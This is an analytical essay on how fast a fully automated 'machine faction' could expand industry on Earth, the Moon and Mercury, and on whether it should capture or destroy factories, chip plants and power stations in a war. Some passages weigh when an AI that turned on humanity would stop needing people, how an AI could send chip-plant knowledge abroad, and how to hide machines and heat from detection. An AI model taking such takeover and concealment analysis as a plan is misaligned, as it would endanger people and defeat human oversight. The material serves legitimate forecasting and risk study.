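Davidson and Hadshar reach the one-year figure for robot factories in two ways. The first starts with American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as its buildings and equipment are worth. (The essay prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot. If it works day and night at twice the average worker's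 pace, it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years because a growing robot population needs new factories, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would replace the human engineers. One appendix instead gives "a few years", which doesn't fit the rest of the essay.

Comparing prices is a weakness of both methods, because much of what American factories make is food, medicine and furniture, which can't be used to build another factory.

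Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. From cost records in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the doubling time halved. They use animals as a guide to how fast robots could eventually double, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also calculate that the doubling time would fall to a few hours before robots filled the Earth, because the world has made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots and could power a hundred trillion, which leaves room for many doublings.

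This probably overstates how much industry could learn as it grows. Mines, power stations and factories already exist on a huge scale, and energy use could grow only about 550-fold before it reached the limit they assume, 5 per cent of sunlight. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, 550-fold growth would cut it from a year to about six weeks. They acknowledge that other kinds of equipment might improve more slowly than robots.

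### Growth rates from input-output tables

Damon Binder's series on the AI industrial explosion avoids counting furniture as factories. Binder trained as a physicist and works for Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from every other industry. The tables show, for example, how much steel and electricity goes into a dollar's worth of machine tools. Binder adds figures for the equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out. He then assumes that robots and computers replace human workers, and calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

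With only one industry, the calculation would be:

λ = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Here a is the share of output that the industry uses up as materials and energy, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the amount of equipment needed to produce one unit of output a year. If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and k is 0.5, the growth rate λ is 0.8 a year. With 398 industries, a, d and k become tables of numbers, and λ is the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together without running out of one another's products. The growth is continuous, so the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ λ.

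*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year with current technology, and 0.48 if all the energy comes from solar farms like those companies build now. Solar is slower because today's solar power industry takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to expand it. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (Binder, 2026) looks for faster methods among those already used on a large scale.

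| Method | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Current technology, mostly burning fuel | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Current technology, if energy cost nothing | about 1.5 | 5½ months |
| Current technology, all solar | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Best mix of known methods | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

Many of the methods that would let industry grow fastest are old. Over seventy years, American industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also meant that each factory needed more equipment. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five. The older mill needs less equipment per tonne of steel, so once robots make labour cheap, an economy of older mills can copy itself faster. A fast-growing faction would also build flimsy machines, because its industry would soon grow so large that a machine built to last thirty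 years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all that time.

The figure of 1.15 appears to leave out construction time. Part 3 makes the same changes to the economy, adds the shortest construction times companies have achieved, and gets 0.88, a doubling time of nine and a half months. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an article for general readers, Binder rounds the result to roughly one doubling a year.

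Fossil fuels could not sustain the faster rate for long. An industry that started from today's energy use and grew at 1.15 a year would use up the world's coal, oil and gas reserves in a little under four years. By then it would be about eighty times larger, which could be enough to fight a war.

#### Doubts about the method

Economists mostly expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that "weak links" hold an economy back, because output depends on the tasks that machines still do badly. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about their work, they forecast that output will be 4 per cent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. By contrast, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth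 dramatically, even if people still did all the research.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Jones and Tonetti are mainly concerned with how slowly an economy reaches full automation, whereas Binder's calculation starts after that point. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly complained that the series shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little sense of how likely it is. A machine faction has by definition automated nearly everything, so for it the question of likelihood is already settled.

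Weak links in its supply chains could still stop such a faction. Binder's tables average over whole industries, so they can't show where an industry depends on a single machine that only one company in the world knows how to build. A faction without that machine might double its steel and power output on schedule and still be unable to make robots.

### Why the first doubling is slow

All these rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of mines, metalworks and machine shops. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (Binder, 2026) calculates how long it would take to reach that point from today's American economy, which makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. It measures progress by energy production, because everything else needs energy and power plants are slow to expand.

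With every factory running around the clock, machinery and metal output would double within months, but energy production would take 2.4 years to double. If building took six months on average and half of all output went into new equipment, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3 years.

Binder expects a military race to push investment very high. But investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because there aren't enough factories that make factory equipment. Tearing down houses and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

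Binder concludes that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation. A faction that went to war as soon as its robots were ready would therefore fight its first two years with roughly the power supply it started with, plus whatever it captured. The calculation assumes today's production methods, so simpler power plants would shorten the delay.

### A solar grid that rebuilds itself in weeks

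Part 4 also calculates how fast Binder's plastic solar film could multiply. The film's *energy payback time*, the time a power source needs to deliver the energy spent building it, is little more than a day. For the whole system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of cable, it is 10.4 days.

A growing faction must also spend energy on the factories that make the film and cable. Binder combines the two costs in an equation that, for this version of the system, works out as:

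1/λ = 10.4 + 154λ

Here λ is the growth rate per day. The left side is the longest payback time that allows growth at that rate. The second term on the right represents the energy spent on the factories. It rises with λ because a faster-growing industry has newer factories, which have had less time to make up for that energy. Aluminium smelters account for nearly a third of this term. The solution is λ = 0.054 per day, a doubling time of 13 days. Adding the time needed to build the factories and process materials raises the doubling time to 16 days.

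| System | Payback time without factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Transport between factories would add more time, but Binder finds that industry's doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if each step of the supply chain delays materials by twelve days.

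He used an AI model, Claude, to work out how light each factory could be, and some of the results are optimistic. His delivery trucks make up for the energy that went into them 19 times faster than today's trucking industry does. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on these figures. If the ten most important processes needed as much equipment as their closest equivalents in the present economy, the 13 days would become only 18.

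A more serious problem is that the calculation covers the power system and the factories that supply it, but not the robots, chips and vehicles that would do the building. Binder says these could slow growth more than energy does and are harder to estimate. His own table shows that with today's machinery, industry would take five and a half months to double even if energy were free. A faction with his solar film but otherwise ordinary factories would therefore take months to double its industry, so the figure of ten days to a month is best treated as a limit on how fast industry could grow. The film also needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

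Other machinery might speed up if it were smaller. An engineer commenting on Part 3 argues that most industrial processes run five times faster in machines a fifth of the size, and estimates that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Most of the small machines would keep making more small machines, while a few would build things at full size. Ovens and electric motors are exceptions, and nobody has built such a shop.

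### From today's power use to panels on all land

Humanity uses about 20 TW. Covering all the world's land with Binder's film would deliver 6 PW, which is 300 times as much, or 8.2 doublings. The table shows how long those doublings would take and how much larger a faction would be than an identical rival that started a year later.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach 6 PW | Advantage from a one-year lead |
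|---|---|---|---|
| 17 months | Today's solar farms | 12 years | 1.6 times |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | 8.2 years | 2 times |
| 5½ months | Today's machinery with free energy | 3.8 years | 4.5 times |
| 1 month | Slow end of Binder's range for the solar grid | 8 months | Leader fills the land before the rival starts |
| 16 days | Binder's grid with batteries and long cables | 4 months | Leader fills the land before the rival starts |

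A faction starting from today's economy would also need time for the slow first years of growth, and it would run short of some metals well before it filled the land. If the doubling time started at a year and halved after every three doublings, industry would fill all the land in about four years.

At 0.9 MJ per watt, building the whole 6 PW system would take 5.4 × 10²¹ J, about a seventh of the energy in the world's fuel reserves. So a faction could burn coal and gas to make its first panels, then use the power from those panels to make the rest.

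### Starting an industry on the Moon

In space, a faction would have to start almost from nothing. Three studies estimate how much it would need to send and how fast the resulting industry could grow. All three were published well before anyone had robots capable of the work.

| Study | Starting equipment | Doubling time | Main doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1980 | 100 tonnes on the Moon | about 1 year | Earth keeps sending the parts that the factory can't make |
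| Metzger and colleagues, 2013, slow version | 12 tonnes on the Moon | about 5 years | Crude machines build better ones until they can make their own electronics |
| Metzger and colleagues, 2013, fast version | 41 tonnes on the Moon | about 2 years | The same, with much faster manufacturing |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013 | 1 square kilometre of solar collectors at Mercury | about 7 months | Mining and refining never hold up the work |

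NASA's version came from a summer study that Freitas, who later made the grey-goo calculations, helped edit. Robots would pave a site on the Moon, dig up soil, separate its elements and make parts for a second factory. The study estimated that an early factory would make roughly 90 to 96 per cent of its own parts, with Earth supplying items such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

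The missing 4 to 10 per cent limits growth, because imports have to double whenever the factory does. A hundred-tonne copy needs at least 4 tonnes from Earth, which is easy to deliver. But at SpaceX's target of 10,000 Starship launches a year, with 23 launches for every 100 tonnes landed, a faction could deliver only about 43,000 tonnes a year. The lunar industry could then add at most about a million tonnes a year, and it would stop doubling once it reached that rate. Even if a full year's additions were all solar arrays, they would supply less than 1 per cent of the power humanity uses now. A lunar industry can therefore become important in a war only after it can make practically everything itself.

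The space scientist Philip Metzger and his colleagues tried to solve this by letting the technology develop on the Moon. The first machines would be simple and depend on imported electronics, and each generation would make a larger share of the next. In the slow version, 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about twenty years becomes 156 tonnes of industry. In the fast version, 41 tonnes becomes as much as 40,000 tonnes. The doubling times in the table are averages inferred from those totals. The low landed mass would suit a faction with few rockets, but protecting a factory from an enemy for twenty years would be difficult.

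Smaller machines would help here too. Shrinking every machine to a fifth of its length makes it 125 times lighter, so a seed factory that would have weighed a million tonnes would weigh 8,000. It would also be easier to hide.

### Dismantling Mercury

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg wanted to know whether a civilisation could gather enough energy to send probes to other galaxies. They proposed taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Mercury is close to the Sun, rich in metal and small enough that lifting a kilogram off it takes only 9 MJ. The first collectors would power the mining of material for more collectors.

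"Eternity in six hours" assumed that half of Mercury was usable and that turning rock into working collectors took five years. Starting from one square kilometre of collectors, the process would consume the planet in 31 years, with about 99 per cent of the mining in the last four, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. Capacity can double in much less than five years because each collector powers the digging for hundreds more before the first of those is ready.

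Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. At that density, the first square kilometre would weigh about 3,900 tonnes, not counting the robots, refineries or launching machinery.

Heat would also limit how fast a faction could dismantle Mercury. Lifting almost the whole planet in four years takes about 1.4 × 10²² W. If just 1 per cent of that energy ended up as heat in the ground, the surface would have to reach 2,400 K to radiate it away, and the rock would melt. Keeping the ground at 1,000 K would stretch the job to about 130 years. Lighter collectors would avoid most of this problem. If they weighed as little as Binder's film, the swarm would need only 2.5 per cent of Mercury, and a faction could lift that much in about six years with the ground at 1,000 K.

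A faction at war wouldn't need a complete swarm. About 2 million square kilometres of collectors near Mercury would match the 6 PW that film could collect from all of Earth's land, assuming the collectors turned a third of the light into power. Reaching that area from the first square kilometre would take 21 doublings, or about twelve years at the same pace.

### Whether growth on Earth would settle the war first

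These numbers matter to a dispute about whether a combatant should expand first on Earth or in space. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson argues that a leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. Earth has room for industry to grow several hundredfold, so this could happen before anyone built much in space. The opposite view is that industry on Earth will eventually hit a limit while industry in space can keep doubling, so whoever starts in space first will end up in control.

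Davidson's argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. He illustrates it with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose one side starts with 60 per cent of the world's output and the other with 40. When the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. If both grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would not change.

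He thinks the most serious objection is that the weaker side can copy the leader. Inventing something is much harder than imitating it, and he doubts that any country could stop rivals from getting hold of a robot and taking it apart. He concludes that the leader could probably outgrow everyone else only if it tried hard to keep its technology secret. War would help the leader by cutting off trade, but it would also leave broken robots on the battlefield for rivals to study.

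#### A year's lead on Earth

If industry keeps doubling every year, a faction that starts a year early stays twice as large as its rival. This is a substantial advantage, but armies with larger ones have lost wars. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the lead grows. By the time the first faction has covered the land, after about four years, it is more than thirteen times larger than the second.

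A one-year lead is decisive by itself only if industry doubles in less than about six weeks, which gives the leader time for all 8.2 doublings before its rival begins. Davidson's position is therefore strong if industry grows very fast, but much weaker otherwise, unless the leader can protect its secrets for several years.

#### A year's lead in space

Suppose the rival is weaker on Earth but lands a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon a year before anyone else. Even if the whole seed consisted of solar arrays, it would produce about 9 megawatts, roughly one two-millionth of the power humanity uses now. It would need to double 21 times to match today's industry and 29 times to match what Earth's land would produce if covered in solar panels.

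At one doubling a year, a one-year head start gives a lead of one doubling, which the stronger faction can cancel by landing 200 tonnes instead of 100. The lunar industry would take 29 years to reach 6 PW, and industry on Earth would have reached that level more than two decades earlier.

If industry doubles every month, a one-year head start on the Moon is worth twelve doublings. To cancel it, the stronger side would have to land about 400,000 tonnes at once, which would take roughly 94,000 Starship launches, so in this case it can't catch up by spending more. But after that first year the lunar industry produces only 37 gigawatts, while the stronger side could have filled Earth's land four months earlier. For the next seventeen months, the faction on the Moon would depend on an enemy with vastly more power failing to find its factories or choosing to leave them alone. It could pass off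 the early work as commercial mining, but probably not once the site was using as much electricity as a large country.

From an equal start, the seed would have to double about three and a half times as fast as industry on Earth to reach 6 PW first. Constant sunlight would speed its growth, but imported parts and the lack of air would slow it. No study gives a good reason to expect so large a difference.

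Davidson reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks seizing resources in space could make a dominant country's position permanent, but would make a country dominant only if a slight lead let it take nearly everything. A stalemate on Earth might create that situation. If two equal factions had each filled half the planet and neither dared to attack, both could grow only in space. A faction that had started there a year earlier would have twice its rival's industry in space if industry doubled every year, and about 4,000 times as much if it doubled every month.

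## Existing factories, power plants and chip plants as a prize

Binder estimated that a faction starting from today's economy could not double its energy production in the first two years. But it might capture a power station in a day. Early in a war, working factories, mines and power plants could therefore be worth more than any amount of ore or sunlight.

A plant is a *prize* if a faction is better off capturing it than building another. Capture means losing machines in the attack, making repairs and keeping forces there to guard the place afterwards. Building also uses resources, but the wait for a new plant is often the greater burden. A warehouse is a poor prize because robots could put up another in weeks. A chip plant that takes years to build could justify heavy losses, as long as it still works when the fighting stops.

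### What takes longest to replace

The two most important companies here are Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, about fifty a year. The table starts with what a faction with plenty of robots would find hardest to replace. The times are rough estimates for companies in peacetime.

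| Prize | Time to replace today | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of chip tools | ASML spent about 20 years developing its most advanced machines | One company for the finest patterns |
| Advanced chip plants | About 3½ years for TSMC's first plant in Arizona | Mostly in Taiwan |
| Mines | 2 to 4 years to build, often after a decade of exploration and permits | One Chilean mine produces about 5 per cent of the world's copper |
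| Power stations and grids | 2 to 3 years for a gas plant, 5 to 10 for a nuclear one, 2 to 4 for a large transformer | Thousands of sites, but three companies make most large gas turbines |
| Ports | 3 to 5 years for a large container terminal | One Chinese company makes most of the biggest cranes |
| Launch sites | 1 to 3 years | All Falcon 9 flights in 2025 used three launch pads |
| Data centres | 4 months to 2 years, if chips are available | Many sites, with the largest mostly in the United States |

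Nuclear plants take longer to build than chip plants, but they rank lower because a faction could get electricity by burning gas or laying out solar film instead. Much of the wait for a transformer comes from full order books at the factories that make them, and a faction that owned those factories could fill its own orders first.

ASML's machines have no substitute. Each one has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can make smooth enough. A faction that did not know how to make the mirrors could not build the machines just by adding more robots.

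Data centres come last because the building is easy to replace, though the chips inside are not. On Forethought's figures, computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of building a data centre on the ground and running it for five years. Raiders could also carry the chips home, which they could not do with a chip plant.

### Four conditions for conquest to pay

A captured plant adds to a faction's strength only if it survives the fighting, the captor can run it, its suppliers keep delivering, and its output still matters once the captor's own industry has grown. Losses at each step compound. If half of a plant survives and the captor gets half the normal output from what is left, the faction gains a quarter of the plant's normal output.

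### Whether the plant survives

An attack can wreck what it was meant to capture. In 2022 Russian forces took the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, one of the largest in Europe, after a siege of nearly three months that left it in ruins.

Defenders can also wreck industrial sites as they retreat. In 1941 retreating Soviet troops blew up the Dnieper dam, which held one of Europe's largest power stations. German engineers got part of the station running again, but German forces wrecked it when they retreated, and it produced no more power until 1947. When Iraqi troops withdrew from Kuwait in 1991, they set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Firefighters put out the last fire that November, but oil production took about two years to recover.

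Chip plants are more fragile than dams or oil wells, and a little dust or a brief power cut can ruin weeks of work. A defender could disable a chip plant for years with a few explosive charges, or even without explosives. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely switch off its machines in Taiwan.

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, wanted Taiwan to turn this weakness into a deterrent. They argued that the United States could no longer count on stopping a Chinese invasion by force, so Taiwan should threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used in 2020, and losing TSMC would have crippled its high-tech industry in the middle of a war. The proposal had several parts:

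- an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed
- plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers and give them refuge abroad
- missiles aimed at chip plants in mainland China
- sanctions on chip exports to China, led by the United States

McKinney and Harris cite a precedent from the Second World War, when Sweden threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. They admit their plan accepts that China would probably succeed if it decided on conquest. They also say no single punishment in the plan would be enough to deter an invasion.

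*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, The National Interest's reply to the proposal, objects that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their own missiles. The objection is weak for a short war. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so few of those in production on the day of an invasion would reach a missile in time, and Taiwan could stockpile chips beforehand.

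The National Interest article also argues, more convincingly, that destroying TSMC could hurt Taiwan more than China, and that a threat does not work just because carrying it out would be damaging. It recommends a chip embargo instead, which would leave the plants standing for Taiwan to use if it held out. If China won, it would inherit the plants but could make little use of them without imported parts and chemicals, so Taiwan might not need to blow them up.

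A machine faction could make this kind of threat more credibly, because human officials may refuse to destroy their own country's industry. When Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's infrastructure in March 1945, his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and many local officials obstructed the order. An automatic system would avoid this problem, but an enemy that only wanted the plant gone could hack it or trick it into firing. The threat would also have little effect on an attacker with its own chip plants, which would only miss out on a gain, while China stood to lose chips it was already buying.

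Fighting over factories, power plants and chip plants could destroy them, which gives both sides a reason to make a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard model of war in which two sides can either divide resources or fight for all of them. Fighting destroys some of the resources, so some division would leave both sides better off. He argues that such deals break down when power is shifting, because the side gaining strength can't be trusted to keep the deal later. Sharing chips could cause this problem if one faction used its share to grow faster than the other.

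### Whether the captor can run it

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) is the best-known argument that occupying an industrial country can be profitable. He studied five cases: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the French occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied western Europe, and the Soviet bloc. He found that ruthless occupiers could suppress resistance and that developed economies had more for them to take. He considered it conservative to count an occupied country as worth half as much as a committed ally.

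He asked a narrower question than a faction would face, because he left out the cost of the conquest itself and of retaliation by other states. He accepted that conquest usually does not pay once these are included.

Under Nazi occupation, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and Denmark delivered about a tenth, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*. Foreign money covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. But Dutch farmers hid 20 to 25 per cent of what they produced.

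French payments to Germany were especially large. The figures below come from *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*.

| Year | Payments (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The first and last figures are low partly because Germany occupied France for only part of those years. The payments add up to about 177 per cent of a year's GDP. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), Germany's own reparations after the First World War came to 83 per cent of a year's GDP and took twice as long to pay. The economists whose work it summarises think France's payments were probably the most that an occupier can extract from "a state [that] is left intact".

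These payments took three years to reach their peak. An industry that doubled every year would grow eightfold in that time, so a fast-growing faction would have much less use for an occupation with such slow returns.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubts that Liberman's findings apply to modern economies. He points out that Liberman could study only conquered countries. France was easy to defeat and may have been easy to occupy for the same reasons, while Britain might have been much harder to exploit. Brooks also thinks that the Soviet bloc, Liberman's only post-1945 case, is evidence against Liberman's findings. One estimate put the cost of the whole Soviet empire as high as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. In 1988 a report that put the subsidies to eastern Europe at $17 billion a year shocked the Soviet premier.

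His criticism of the Soviet case is convincing, but it doesn't affect the figures for western Europe. A bigger difficulty for Liberman is that much of a modern economy's wealth depends on what people know. Brooks gives several reasons why this makes conquest less profitable:

- Skilled people can flee.
- Machines that an occupier ships home may be of little use without the workers who know them.
- An occupier can tell whether a miner is working, but not whether an engineer is thinking hard about a problem.
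- Close supervision tends to reduce innovation, and investors avoid places where the ruler might seize their money.

A captor that brought its own AI engineers and robots would avoid most of these problems, because it would not need to keep workers from fleeing or attract investors. But it could still lose the knowledge needed to run the plant. Brooks recalls that when Iraqi forces searched the computers in Kuwait City's banks in 1990, they found that the money had already been transferred out electronically. An AI system that ran a chip plant could likewise send its production recipes abroad and erase the originals. Making an advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, so the captor might have every machine and still need months or years to learn how to use them together.

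If the AI system didn't erase itself in time, the captor might gain far more than earlier conquerors did. A captured engineer can work in only one place, but a captor that got the AI to cooperate could run copies of it in every plant the captor owned.

### Factions that still need people

In an essay, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has argued that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself, because people run the power grid and make its spare parts. People also make AI chips, which last about five to seven years, according to the essay. Much of the knowledge needed to make the chips exists only in engineers' heads, and companies without it have found it hard to copy.

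The essay argues that an AI system trying to work all this out for itself would have to practise first, because otherwise it would be staking its future on untested skills. People would notice the system learning to make chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It might be able to enslave or persuade the necessary workers, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in different countries.

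One reader replied that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader thinks the interesting question is how long an AI would need people, since the answer is obviously more than zero days. This criticism is fair, because the essay shows that killing everyone immediately would be reckless but doesn't estimate how soon the danger to the AI would pass.

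A faction that lost its chip production in a war would fall behind its rivals long before its last chip failed. At Forethought's assumed failure rate of 9 per cent a year, three-quarters of its chips would still work after three years. A rival that started with the same amount of computing and doubled it every year would by then have eight times its original amount, more than ten times what the faction had left.

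#### How far robots reduce the dependence

Machines already carry silicon wafers around modern chip plants and process them with little human handling. But every advanced chip plant still relies on people to install and repair the equipment and work out why chips are coming out faulty.

AI Impacts notes that robots with hands as good as a person's would still lack these skills, as most people do. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports this. In 2023 the company postponed production there by about a year because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. This happened even though TSMC already knew how to build such a plant, had plenty of money and faced no enemy.

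The plant did start production, so the skills can be moved. Robots would have a large advantage over human trainees, because once one robot had learned to install a machine, its owner could copy the skill to all the others. Dependence on people could therefore end quite suddenly, though at different times in different industries, with chip making probably among the last.

A faction that captured Taiwan's chip plants but killed or drove away their engineers would lose much of the plants' value. It would need to keep the engineers fed, housed and willing to work, which would give it a practical reason not to convert the surrounding land. This would protect only places with skills the faction lacked, and only until its robots had learned them.

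### Whether the suppliers come with it

A plant usually handles one step in a long production chain. Brooks gives the example of a car whose engine, body panels, suspension and transmission come from four different countries. An invader who seized the transmission factory would have to build the missing factories, convert others or buy the parts from abroad. Each option would cost money that an invader didn't have to spend when one country made the whole car. Brooks adds that companies would soon replace a supplier in occupied territory, since it might be bombed, cut off or placed under sanctions.

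His figures are from the 1990s, but advanced chips remain an extreme example of the same problem. TSMC's plants in Taiwan depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands and specialised chemicals from Japan. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the plants inoperable because they rely on constant contact with suppliers around the world.

Power stations have fewer suppliers, but they can also be useless to whoever captures them. In March 2022 Russian forces captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, with its reactors intact. Three years later Ukraine was still without the plant, and Russia was getting no electricity from it. Operators had shut down all six reactors, many staff had left, and the destruction of a dam downstream had drained the reservoir that supplied the plant's cooling water.

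The value of a plant depends on what its captor already holds. Taiwan's chip plants would be worth little to a faction that had no other part of the supply chain, but a great deal to one that already controlled the Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers and lacked only the plants. A war over the chip industry might therefore start slowly and become much fiercer as one side came close to holding the whole supply chain.

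### Whether the captor soon outgrows it

Suppose a faction captures a plant worth 10 per cent of everything it already owns. The plant works perfectly but never expands, while the rest of the faction's industry keeps doubling.

| Doublings since capture | Faction's own capital | Captured plant | Plant's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 10 | 0.3% |
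| 10 | 102,400 | 10 | 0.01% |

If industry doubles every year, the plant has become a minor asset after five years. With monthly doubling, that takes five months.

The table understates the plant's value because the faction could use its output to build more industry. The faction would then start with 110 units instead of 100 and stay 10 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. That advantage is the same as a head start of:

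log₂(1.10) = 0.14 doublings

Capturing the plant gives the faction a head start of 50 days if its industry doubles every year, or about four days if it doubles every month. If the faction gets only a quarter of the plant's value, as in the earlier example of damage and poor output, the head start at yearly doubling falls to 13 days. A campaign that used all the faction's new production for two weeks would then delay its growth by more than the plant advanced it.

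The calculation treats all capital as interchangeable, which is wrong for chip plants. Capturing most factories would save a faction a few days or weeks, but capturing the right chip plant could save it years. If a faction can't make chips and needs three years to build its own plant, growth in everything that uses chips may stall until the plant is finished. For an industry that otherwise doubles every year, capturing a working plant could prevent the loss of up to three doublings, leaving the industry up to eight times larger than if the faction had waited. A stockpile that lasted a year would reduce this to two doublings, or a factor of four.

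Capturing a plant also deprives the enemy of it. The next table shows possible outcomes for a defender's plant worth 10 units, when both factions start with 100 units of industry. The lead is the time the defender would need to grow to the attacker's present size.

| What happens to the plant | Attacker : defender | Lead if industry doubles yearly | Lead if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker captures it intact | 110 : 90 | 106 days | 9 days |
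| The attacker gets a quarter of its value | 102.5 : 90 | 68 days | 6 days |
| The attacker destroys it | 100 : 90 | 55 days | 5 days |

Destroying the plant gives the attacker just over half the lead that capturing it intact would. If the attacker expected to get only a quarter of the plant's value, capture would add less than two weeks to the lead, even at yearly doubling. A missile strike is usually much cheaper than an invasion and occupation, so the attacker would do better to destroy most plants than to capture them.

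## Earth as a place to fight from and to deny to an enemy

If destroying an enemy's plants usually takes fewer resources than capturing them, each faction needs *shelter*, or protection from attack, for its own machines. It also needs *position*, the advantage a location gives in reaching the enemy. Earth could be worth fighting over for both, even to a faction that had no use for its ores or sunlight. It could also have denial value, because holding it would keep an enemy from using it.

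### Rock, water and air as shelter

A weapon has to get through whatever covers its target, so the mass of material above each square metre gives a rough comparison.

| Cover | Mass per square metre |
|---|---|
| Thin radiator panel on a satellite | 2.4 kg |
| Earth's whole atmosphere | 10 tonnes |
| 1 km of seawater | about 1,000 tonnes |
| 1 km of rock, on Earth or the Moon | about 2,600 tonnes |

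The atmosphere gives less protection than rock, but it protects everything on the planet. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded some 30 kilometres above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with roughly thirty times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The blast broke windows and injured more than a thousand people, but killed nobody. The same asteroid would have hit the Moon at full speed, because the Moon has almost no atmosphere to slow it.

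Rock gives the best protection, and armies already use it. The United States built a command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, under about 600 metres of granite. But the Moon and the asteroids have rock too, so a faction doesn't need Earth to shelter underground.

Deep tunnels also trap heat. A metre of rock lets through about 3 watts per square metre for each degree of temperature difference. If a factory one kilometre down ran 100 degrees hotter than the surface, the heat escaping through the rock would be:

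3 × 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3 W/m²

At that rate, a one-gigawatt data centre would have to spread over more than 3,000 square kilometres of tunnels. Its owner would instead pump the heat to the surface, where an enemy could find the outlets and wreck them.

Deep water avoids most of this trouble, and no other world in the inner solar system has any. Navies already hide missile submarines in it, though their reactors can release more than 100 megawatts of heat. Seawater blocks infrared light, so a satellite can't see a warm machine a kilometre down, and a gigawatt of heat would warm 240 cubic metres of water a second by only one degree. But the pressure at that depth is about 100 times that at the surface, and sunlight and most radio signals don't reach it, so the machines would need reactors or power cables and could communicate only by cable or sound. The deep sea would therefore suit a protected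 reserve of computers and weapons better than a whole industry.

### Why satellites are hard to hide

A satellite has to radiate its heat, which stands out against the cold sky. A one-gigawatt data centre in orbit would give off about as much heat as an asteroid three kilometres wide in the middle of the asteroid belt. NASA's WISE space telescope, which had a mirror only 40 centimetres across, detected the heat of more than 150,000 asteroids, many of them a few kilometres wide.

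On Earth, a faction could spread the same gigawatt of heat over 1,000 square kilometres of coastal water. That would add 1 watt per square metre to the 238 that the planet radiates on average, and clouds and weather change the local figure by far more. A compact power station would still show up clearly, so hiding heat on Earth takes a large area and a lot of cooling water.

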